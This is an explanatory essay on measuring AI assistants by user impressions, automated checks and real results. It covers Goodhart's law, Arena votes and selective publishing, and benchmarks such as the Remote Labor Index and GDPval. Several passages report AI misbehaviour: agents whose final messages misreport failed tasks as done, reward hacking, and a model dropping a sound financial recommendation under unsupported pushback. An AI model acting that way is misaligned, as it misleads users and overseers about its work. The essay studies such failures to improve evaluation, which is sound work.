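# Measuring AI assistants by real results, and stating the desired output in advance

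## Impressions, checks and results: what can be measured

An AI assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and returns a piece of work, such as an answer, a draft or a change to some software. Most assistants run on large language models, which are systems that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Assistants that can also act, by running commands or editing files, are called agents. People who build, buy or rely on these systems need a way to tell whether the work is good. They can ask users, look at what the work led to, or write down in advance what good work must contain and check the work against that.

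Impressions, checks and results often agree. They disagree most when an output reads well but is wrong, and much of the debate over how to evaluate assistants is about such outputs. Each kind of measurement happens at a different stage of a request, so it helps to follow one request from beginning to end.

### From request to result

A programmer notices that a login page lets people in with an empty password, and tells a coding agent to "fix this bug". The bug comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The programmer and the mishaps that follow are invented.

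The three-word request leaves open whether a missing password value counts as an empty one, whether the site should record the blocked attempt, and whether every other way of signing in must keep working as before. If the programmer would reject a fix over any of these points, the request is *underspecified*, meaning it lacks information needed to tell a right output from a wrong one. A *specification* supplies that information by stating, before the work begins, what the output must do or contain. Here, it could state that the fix must make the page refuse empty and missing passwords, log each refusal and change nothing else. Anthropic's guide considers a task clear enough if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict of pass or fail. The guide also describes a task to write a script in which the instructions didn't specify where to save it but the tests checked one particular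 location, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own.

The agent now returns some changed code and a message that the bug is gone. The message is a claim about the code, and it may be false. Anthropic makes the same distinction using a travel agent program that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". The program has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

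The programmer reads the message, skims the changes and clicks the thumbs-up. That click is an *impression measure*, a score based on how users or raters feel about an output. Other examples are ratings out of five, users' estimates of the time they saved, and votes between two answers shown side by side, which the next section covers. These scores are easy to collect and available immediately. They also capture things that few tests cover, such as whether the explanation made sense to this particular person. But the thumbs-up doesn't show that the changes work, because nobody has yet tried to log in with an empty password.

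A check tests the output. In Anthropic's version of the case, one automated test submits an empty password, another leaves the password out, and the agent passes only if the page refuses both. Further checks look for the blocked attempt in the security log and scan the code for common flaws, and a language model marks the quality of the code against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A software test of this kind is an *automated grader*, a program that marks an output pass or fail. All of these checks compare the output with criteria that somebody chose. If they chose the criteria before the agent began, the checks serve as a working specification.

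But suppose the agent stopped empty passwords by blocking every login without a password. Some of the company's staff sign in through a separate identity service and have no password on this site. Both tests pass, but these staff cannot log in. The fix is a *false positive*, a wrong or unusable output that the measure counts as good. The programmer's earlier thumbs-up had also counted it as good. Graders also make the opposite mistake and fail correct work. Anthropic mentions one that penalised the answer "96.12" because the key read "96.124991…".

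On Monday the staff complain, and a colleague removes the change. *Outcome measures* score what the output led to at this stage: whether the team accepted the code, how long the whole job took, whether a client would accept the project, or whether a forecast came true. (Anthropic uses "outcome" more narrowly, for the state of the test environment when the agent stops. A reservation in the database would count, even if the traveller never boarded.) Outcome measures tend to be slow. According to Anthropic, comparing two versions of a product on live users takes days or weeks, and monitoring a live system reveals problems only after they have reached someone. Results also depend on things other than the assistant. For example, a careful reviewer can repair a bad fix, and a company can drop a product after the assistant has written an excellent fix for it.

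### What a measure stands in for

Hardly anyone can directly observe what they ultimately care about, so people measure a *proxy* instead, a quantity that is easier or quicker to observe. If the programmer wants a login page that works, the thumbs-up and the two tests are all proxies. Even "the team accepted the code" is a proxy if the company wants software that still works in three years.

Whether a score is a proxy therefore depends on what the person wants. Someone who asks an assistant for a bedtime story may want only to please a child, and then the child's pleasure is the goal itself. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability in terms of the "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" with which specified users achieve specified goals. Effectiveness includes accuracy and completeness, efficiency concerns the time, effort, money and materials people use,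 and satisfaction is a separate component. Satisfaction is therefore worth measuring, but it is a mistake to treat a satisfaction score as a measure of accuracy.

The distinction between objective and subjective qualities is related to this one and easy to confuse with it. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) classify accuracy, coherence, relevance, clarity and efficiency as objective, and politeness, conversation structure, satisfaction and motivation as subjective. This classification covers the qualities of a conversation but not how they are scored. If a tester asks users whether an answer was accurate, the quality is objective, but the measure is still an impression measure because the score comes from what the users believed.

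*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score, and so towards proxies. The paper is advice for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators state precisely what they intend to measure before they run anything, and that they compare the automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Those judgements come from people deliberately marking the outputs, not from customers' clicks.

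### A hundred answers

An invented example illustrates the gap between approval and correctness. A user asks an assistant 100 questions and gets 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The user approves 54 of the right answers and 26 of the wrong ones.

Approval is then 80%, and a developer who saw only that figure might be content. But the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the user approves, is 26 out of 40, or 65%. This differs from the share of approved answers that are wrong, which is 26 out of 80, or 32.5%. The false positive rate measures how well the user catches errors, while the second figure measures the risk of acting on an approved answer, which also depends on how many errors the assistant makes.

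The developer now tunes the assistant for user approval. Its answers become warmer and more confident, and the user approves 57 of the 60 right answers and 35 of the 40 wrong ones.

| Invented example, 100 answers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers approved | 54 | 57 |
| Wrong answers approved | 26 | 35 |
| Approval | 80% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 65% | 87.5% |
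| Share of approved answers that are right | 67.5% | 62% |

Approval has risen by twelve points while correctness has stayed at 60%, and nine of the twelve new approvals went to wrong answers. Approval has also become less informative. Before the tuning, an approved answer had a 67.5% chance of being right, compared with 60% for all answers. Afterwards, an approved answer has only a 62% chance of being right.

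This user used to approve 90% of right answers, so an assistant that got all 100 questions right would have scored 90%. Greater correctness alone could not have produced a score of 92%, so something about the way the answers won approval must have changed. A developer who had never measured the user's approval of right and wrong answers separately could not infer this, and would conclude that the product had improved.

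The numbers in this example were chosen so that tuning for approval did not improve correctness. It could well have done so, because users here approve right answers more often than wrong ones. The example also depends on a reliable record of which answers are right. Evaluators seldom have that for every answer, which is a large part of why they measure approval instead.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind the example is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. Around 1970 he and his colleagues found an apparently stable relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one reason for lifting direct controls on bank lending, since it could apparently use interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the broad measure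 of money that the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower one. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the rule change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive interest rates. Some borrowers could arguably profit by immediately depositing the money they borrowed.

Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He presented this observation as a "jocular footnote" at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, saying that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses.

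Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's broader wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from a chapter by Keith Hoskin. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, was writing about the audit of British universities rather than the money supply. One of her examples is that examinations become less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects good results.

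Why should a remark about central banks hold for proxies in general? Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, start from a very simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus random error:

score = quality + error

Whoever picks the outputs with the highest scores picks those with high quality and also those with lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, the average quality of outputs with a given score is

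score × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and measurement error have equal variances, an output that scores 4 has an average quality of 2, and the rest is luck. A more exact measure narrows the gap, but only a measure with no error closes it. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean when they write that the effect "cannot be avoided".

This result is milder than Strathern's sentence. In the simple model, a higher score still means higher quality on average, though less than the score suggests. The same was true of the invented user before the tuning, when keeping only the approved answers would have raised the share of right ones from 60% to 67.5%. A measure stops being a good one only when something damages the link between score and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways this happens.

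The link between the score and the goal may hold only within the range where people first observed it. Longer explanations might go with better answers up to a page or so, but ten pages is outside that range. Someone may also change the score without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. The tuning in the example worked this way, since an assured tone affected approval but not correctness. Finally, people with other aims may respond to the measure. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who alter their own data, at some cost, because a prediction model will use it to assess them. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when an AI system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed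 to measure, which a later section covers.

People can optimise a proxy without training a model on it. A team that tries twenty versions of an instruction and keeps the one users like best has optimised for approval, and so has a buyer who picks the top-ranked assistant. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the damage depends on how much optimising power goes into the proxy. Goodhart's law applies to checks and results as well as impressions. An agent under pressure to pass tests can learn the tests, and a team that counts accepted code changes can end up with many trivial ones.

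### Which measure should win

Some people think the person who made a request can best judge whether the output met it. Others think output is good if it achieves its purpose, whatever readers felt about it. A third group thinks the criteria must be written before the output is produced, because fluent writing can lead a judge to change them.

Most evaluators combine the three. Anthropic recommends automated tests for speed, monitoring of live systems to learn how agents perform in practice, and periodic human review to keep the graders accurate, so that one layer catches what another misses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also suggests a layered approach.

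When the layers conflict, someone still has to decide what to do. In the invented example, users approved 26 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones, so approval and correctness disagreed on 32 of the first 100 answers. After the tuning they disagree on 38, and the developer must choose whether to release the new version. Someone who gives users the last word would release it, and would want to know why users rejected some right answers, since a correct answer may not help the person who asked. Someone who goes by results would see no improvement and nine more wrong answers that users accept. Someone who wants the criteria first would ask who judged 60 of the answers to be right, and whether they defined "right" before reading them.

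## The case for asking users

Some people would let users make the final judgment of an answer, because the person who makes a request usually knows things about it that others don't. Someone who asks for a simple dinner knows what is in the cupboard and who is coming to eat. A tester could specify that a good answer contains a recipe, four portions and a shopping list, but an answer could contain all three and still be useless to the person who asked.

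Most requests also have no single correct answer to check a response against. There is no one correct condolence letter, and even many mathematical requests lack a definite answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues studied requests from Arena, a public website where people compare AI models. Arena had tagged 8,035 of the requests as mathematical, but a language model classified only 2,773 of those as having a definite, verifiable answer.

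Another weakness of a fixed test is that it covers only what its writers thought of. People on a live site bring new problems every day, so the questions can change as models improve and people find new uses for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), though otherwise highly critical of Arena, credits it with this advantage over academic multiple-choice tests.

Outsiders who read a conversation may not judge it as the user would. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that helps people with recipes and DIY. Outside annotators agreed well with each other, with a correlation of 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 none), but their correlation with the users' own ratings was only 0.24. Supporters of user ratings can argue that the annotators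 missed something the users had experienced. But the low figure may also mean that individual ratings are noisy, since equally satisfied users can give different scores.

### Blind votes

Asking people to choose between two answers avoids the problem of differing scales. Arena has done this since 2023, first as Chatbot Arena and then as LMArena, and took its present name in late January 2026. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying the vote. Jung and colleagues analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, and visitors picked a winner in 72.5% of them.

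Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every AI model a single score, R. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

If A scores 1,300 and B scores 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win 1 ÷ (1 + 0.562), or 64%, of the votes that produce a winner. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. A win over a strong model therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one.

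Voters may also favour an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. Arena's *style control* tries to separate this effect from the rest of a model's appeal. It adds *covariates* to the calculation, which are extra measured quantities that might explain a vote. Here they are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases:

log-odds that A wins = (R_A − R_B) × (ln 10 ÷ 400) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headings) + …

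The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Without the b terms, this is the previous formula rearranged. The calculation can estimate the b terms because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and A's extra length accounts for 40 of them. The style-controlled lead is then 60 points, so A would win about 59% of votes if the two wrote answers of equal length and format.

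Style control can remove some of the credit a longer answer earned by including more of what the person needed. It also doesn't correct for a confident tone, and voters sometimes prefer a wrong answer that is well presented.

A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. About 30% of the requests that Jung and colleagues examined concerned programming and AI. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Some votes carry little information. More than 1,000 requests were just greetings, such as "hi there", and people still chose a winner 79% of the time.

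Supporters of voting can answer much of this by sorting the votes better. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the categories they care about and recalculates the ranking from the votes in them. Their mathematics data also give some support to asking users. When both answers were correct, so that an answer key would have scored them as equal, people still picked a winner 56% of the time. The winning answers tended to stand out for qualities such as brevity, fuller explanation or clear structure.

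### What a task score misses

The best evidence from real people on this point concerns voice assistants. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States. Each person talked to one of seven systems for up to ten minutes and then rated it from 1 to 6. In 284 conversations, the assistant had to carry out actions such as booking a flight or changing a calendar in a simulated environment, and software recorded how many of the required steps it completed.

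| Voice assistant | Steps completed | Satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 67.7% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 55.7% | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 |

Across the seven systems, the correlation between progress and satisfaction was 0.87, so people generally preferred the assistants that got more done. One exception was GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, which completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni but received a slightly lower rating. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, but the extra progress brought no visible gain in satisfaction. This may be because the assistant's voice or language kept changing, which 31% of its dissatisfied users mentioned, against 7% for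 all systems together.

Of the 621 people who reported any dissatisfaction, 43% complained that the assistant sounded robotic or unnatural, and 24% that it failed to carry out the task. A count of completed steps would capture only the second complaint.

The setting probably made satisfaction follow success more closely than it would in ordinary use. During the action tasks, participants saw a panel showing which steps the assistant had completed, and they earned an extra dollar for finishing a goal-oriented task. Averaging the ratings also helped, because individual quirks largely cancel out over dozens of conversations. In the study of recipes and DIY, the correlation between a single conversation's progress and its rating was only 0.26, but average satisfaction can still be a decent guide to which assistant is better.

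Two projects from October 2026 examine more closely what task scores leave out, but with simulated users. For *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people with different needs and habits, each described on a card the assistant never saw. They tested 20 assistants on tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Software tests or other task-specific checks scored the work, and a language model separately judged whether the assistant had met the needs the simulated user expressed.

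The program passed its tests in 4,594 of the coding conversations, but in 43.8% of these the assistant left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet. For example, one simulated user wanted to be walked through a solution. The program worked and the example reached the right number, but the assistant wrongly explained what one of the subtractions was removing. The assistants also ranked differently on tasks and needs. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on tasks and fifth on needs, while GPT-6 Astra came third on tasks and first on needs.

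These results show that the tests were incomplete, but not necessarily that user satisfaction is the better measure. A judge assigned the needs score using criteria that the researchers had fixed before the conversations began, and the score didn't record how anyone felt. Someone who favours written specifications could therefore cite the same finding as a reason to write fuller ones.

One of the finance conversations also shows a danger in pleasing the user. A simulated client challenged Astra's recommendation to protect an investment with put options (contracts that give the right to sell at a set price) but offered no new facts. Astra withdrew the recommendation. Its score against the experts' criteria fell from 64.8 to 53.4, although it received full credit for meeting all three needs the client expressed.

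### When users believe a false report

*PersonaCUABench* applies a similar method to agents that operate a web browser. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 74 tasks with existing checks and ran each one first with its original instructions, then with requests rewritten by simulated users, such as an older person or a busy manager. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 to 0.441. The simulated users also rated the work from 1 to 5.

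The user's rating was sometimes a better measure than the automatic check. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer to a freelancer, so the agent prepared the offer and stopped. The check failed the agent because it hadn't sent the offer, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Stops that users had asked for made up 11.2% of the cases in which a rewritten request scored below the original. Among requests that agents fully completed according to the check, only 62.7% of the rewritten ones received the top user rating, compared with 84.1% of the originals.

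However, most of the lost points were real failures. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong. Users often didn't notice. On action tasks, the agent lost points in 205 cases without having stopped at the user's request, and in 75 of these its final message misreported what had happened.

| Failed action tasks, excluding requested stops | Accurate final message | Misreported outcome |
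|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction on delivery (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.47 |
| User believed the task was done | 41% | 55% |
| Satisfaction after seeing what changed on the site | 2.31 | 2.63 |

This is a reason against letting users make the final judgment, since an agent could raise its ratings by hiding its failures. The comparison doesn't prove that the false messages caused the higher ratings, because the gap was almost as large after users saw what had changed on the site. The misreported runs may also have differed in some other way, perhaps by coming closer to success. Still, users mistook a worrying share of failures for successes, whatever the cause.

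An obvious remedy is to ask users later, once they have seen the result. Li and colleagues found some support for this. When simulated users rated action tasks on delivery, a successful task had a 62% chance of receiving a higher rating than a failed one (counting ties as half). After the users saw the site, that chance rose to 76%. Part of the improvement is spurious, though, because the users still had the original instructions and, after checking the site, also marked agents down for stopping where the users had asked them to.

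The pattern is plausible, but its size among real customers is unknown, because the same language model played every user and gave every rating. When two human annotators rated a sample of the work, each matched the simulated rating exactly only about 37% of the time, though they came within one point nearly 80% of the time.

### The best of 27

Asking users can also mislead when companies choose which of their results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models to Arena.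 The paper's conference slides still call large-scale evaluation by users a valuable signal when "done right".

Publishing the best of many scores inflates it even if every version is equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 such variants, with independent bell-curve errors as in Manheim and Garrabrant's model. The standard error is the typical size of these errors. Any one variant has a 2.28% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one of them does is

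1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 46%

On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high.

The size of this effect depends on the number of votes. When a model faces opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its Arena score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes that produce a winner. With 300 votes per variant, the best of 27 would score about 40 points too high. With 3,000 votes, it would score about 13 points too high, enough to make an evenly matched model appear to have an expected win rate of 52%.

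Arena replied in 2025 that the boost is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. The arithmetic broadly supports this. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 pre-release votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes would halve the excess. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the research found a much larger gain, about 100 points from ten variants. Arena objected that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Ten equally good variants would produce such a gain by luck alone only if each had fewer than 30 votes.

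Arena was less convincing about a test in which the researchers submitted the same model twice and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could easily be noise. But a company that is allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about access to data. According to Singh and colleagues, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's comparisons, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The researchers tested whether this data helps by training a model with and without it. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how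 human voters would respond. This does limit the evidence, although ArenaHard's questions come from Arena and its scores correlate highly with Arena's.

A company can also gain votes by making a version that people really prefer. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for Arena, where the ordinary version performed significantly worse. More votes would not have corrected this, because the voters' preference was real. Arena generally sees tuning models to the preferences of millions of people as "a positive thing". Anyone whose goal is user satisfaction can agree, provided the public gets the same model the voters saw, but for those who use votes as a proxy for accuracy or usefulness, such tuning is a case of Goodhart's law.

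In its reply, Arena set out three preliminary plans. It would state that every developer may test several variants, and it would mark the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena withdrew without notice, compared with 47 on its official list. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes after release. Arena has since released the 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, which gives smaller developers some of the data that large ones collect through their own models. It did not plan to publish every private score or limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time, as critics had demanded. The provisional label would address lucky scores, but a developer could still test dozens of personalities and release the one voters liked best.

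## The case for judging by results

People who would judge assistants by results care about what the answers achieve, which may not change when a company tries dozens of chatbot personalities and releases the one voters like best. In the login example, they would check whether an empty password opens the page, however confident the agent's message was.

Users also usually want an output for what it does. Someone who asks for a tax calculation wants to pay the right amount of tax, and a calculation that looks convincing doesn't help them if the tax office rejects it.

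Results can also reveal problems that nobody thought to write down, as when the login fix locked out staff who had no password. A specification would have caught that mistake only if its writer had remembered those staff.

Because real results take so long to collect, evaluators often use substitutes that are further from real use but quicker.

### Software tests

Automated graders are the cheapest option. Once someone has written the tests, a computer can run them on any number of attempts, and a persuasive final message doesn't affect the result. Running the agent is cheap too. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) did 63 runs of Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. This cost $75, or about $1.20 per run, and half the runs took less than 5.4 minutes. They published the results the day after the model came out.

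Software tests are only useful for work whose success a program can check. A test can check what happens when someone submits an empty password, but not whether a client would like an advertisement. Even in programming, code that passes its tests may not be usable, as a later section explains using SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

When no program can grade the work, people can compare it with work that somebody paid for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, does this for 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, 3D models, video advertisements, music and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

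Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work, called the gold-standard deliverable. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

An agent receives the brief and the files, and must finish without asking questions. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators forgive small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones. Each project gets up to three independent evaluations, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

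An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluating one agent on all 240 projects takes up to 137 hours. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set. These projects were cheaper than average, with a combined price of $1,720 out of $143,991 for the whole set. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes.

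The top rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, but the usual formula provides a rough guide:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the automation rate and n is the number of projects. For Claude Fable 5, the top-scoring model, this gives 1.96 × √(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ 240), or 4.6 percentage points.

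| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | ±2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | ±2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | ±3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | ±3.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 | ±4.6 |

If the projects were a random sample of similar freelance work, Fable 5's rate on all such work would probably be between 11% and 20%. The rise since October 2025 is much too large to be chance, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be. Scale Labs says it scores only the 230 projects it keeps private, although the published rates fit a total of 240. With 230 projects, Fable 5's margin of error would be 4.7 points.

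An earlier figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was finished. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

The testers also improved the conditions, so better models may not account for the whole rise. In 2025 the average attempt cost $2.34, and agents had about an hour. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the newer setup, which gives agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below the median project's original cost of $200.

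The models probably matter a great deal, though. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the testers had already added software and extended the time limit before they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. The published scores don't show how much of the later rise came from the remaining changes, such as the critic.

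### How reliable the evaluators are

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was good enough, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to spot.

The researchers also rechecked every success, which protects the score against false positives. To look for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, they re-examined one agent's attempt on each of 50 random projects and found no such errors. This shows that wrongful rejections were uncommon, but the sample is too small to show that they were negligible beside a score of 2.5%. If evaluators wrongly rejected 5.8% of attempts, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.942^50 ≈ 5%). Had they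 wrongly rejected just 5% of attempts, the true success rate would have been about three times the reported score.

Replacing the evaluators with a language model would save a lot of time, but the Center for AI Safety found that it inflated the scores. Its staff built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. They adjusted its strictness until its overall pass rate on older agents matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer agents, it was far too generous:

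| Agent | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them. The Center blames the inflated scores on AI models' difficulty operating professional software. For example, one project required a 3D design of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. Anyone who looked only at the picture could easily have missed the problem. Judging by results protects against persuasive work only if somebody examines the results properly.

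### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. The tasks take experts seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The researchers collected three attempts per task from each model and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model requires about a year of full-time expert work. OpenAI offers a cheaper automated grader but doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

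In the original GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's results for a newer model, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), omit GDPval but include other tests of computer-based work, such as Agents' Last Exam (59.3%) and AutomationBench (41.4%).

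The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 news roundup, reports that Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on it, over 100 more than Fable 5. But in the version that Brand and Burnham examined, an AI judge compares models only with each other, so the scores can't show how often a model would match a professional.

The experts' comparisons are partly a matter of taste. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work came from AI, since one model, Grok, occasionally mentioned its own name. Appearance also mattered. Opus 4.1 stood out for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points just by telling it to check its work more carefully, mainly to avoid formatting errors. A client may reasonably care about formatting, but finding out whether a report's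 figures are right requires a separate check.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. Unlike in GDPval, the agent must find the relevant material among many unrelated files. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, and its folders also contain another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere. A language model marks the answer against a list of facts. Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30%, for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The designers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI models, so scores on ordinary work in these professions might be higher.

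### From projects to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham mainly object that the tasks in all three benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions and returns one set of outputs. Human workers often have to find out what a client wants, respond to feedback and take account of their company's policies and plans. An agent could therefore score very highly without being able to do anybody's whole job.

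An invented example shows how large this gap can be. A consultant works 40 hours a week and spends 24 of them on self-contained tasks. An agent learns to do all of those tasks perfectly, but the consultant needs 6 hours to write the instructions and check the results. The consultant's working week falls from 40 hours to 22. That would transform the job, and the firm might need fewer consultants, but it would still need someone for the other 16 hours of work.

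Brand and Burnham similarly expect that higher scores will go with greater usefulness, and that people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. This distinction matters because people cite the scores in debates about employment. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) presents the rise to 15.8% alongside figures on job cuts that companies attribute to AI.

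The Remote Labor Index deliberately uses self-contained work. Scale AI argues that freelance projects show most clearly what agents can do on their own, because each is a complete piece of work with a clear brief and a price. Brand and Burnham partly agree, since freelancers normally work with less background information than employees. This argument is convincing for freelance projects, but it doesn't extend the results to jobs that depend on colleagues and ongoing contact with clients. Mazeika and colleagues excluded such work and acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at it.

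Other exclusions made the index harder. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do, which could be higher or lower.

OpenAI's researchers also accept much of the objection. They found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions left out some context, and they plan more interactive versions. For now, a high GDPval score mainly shows what a model can do after someone has worked out exactly what to ask for.

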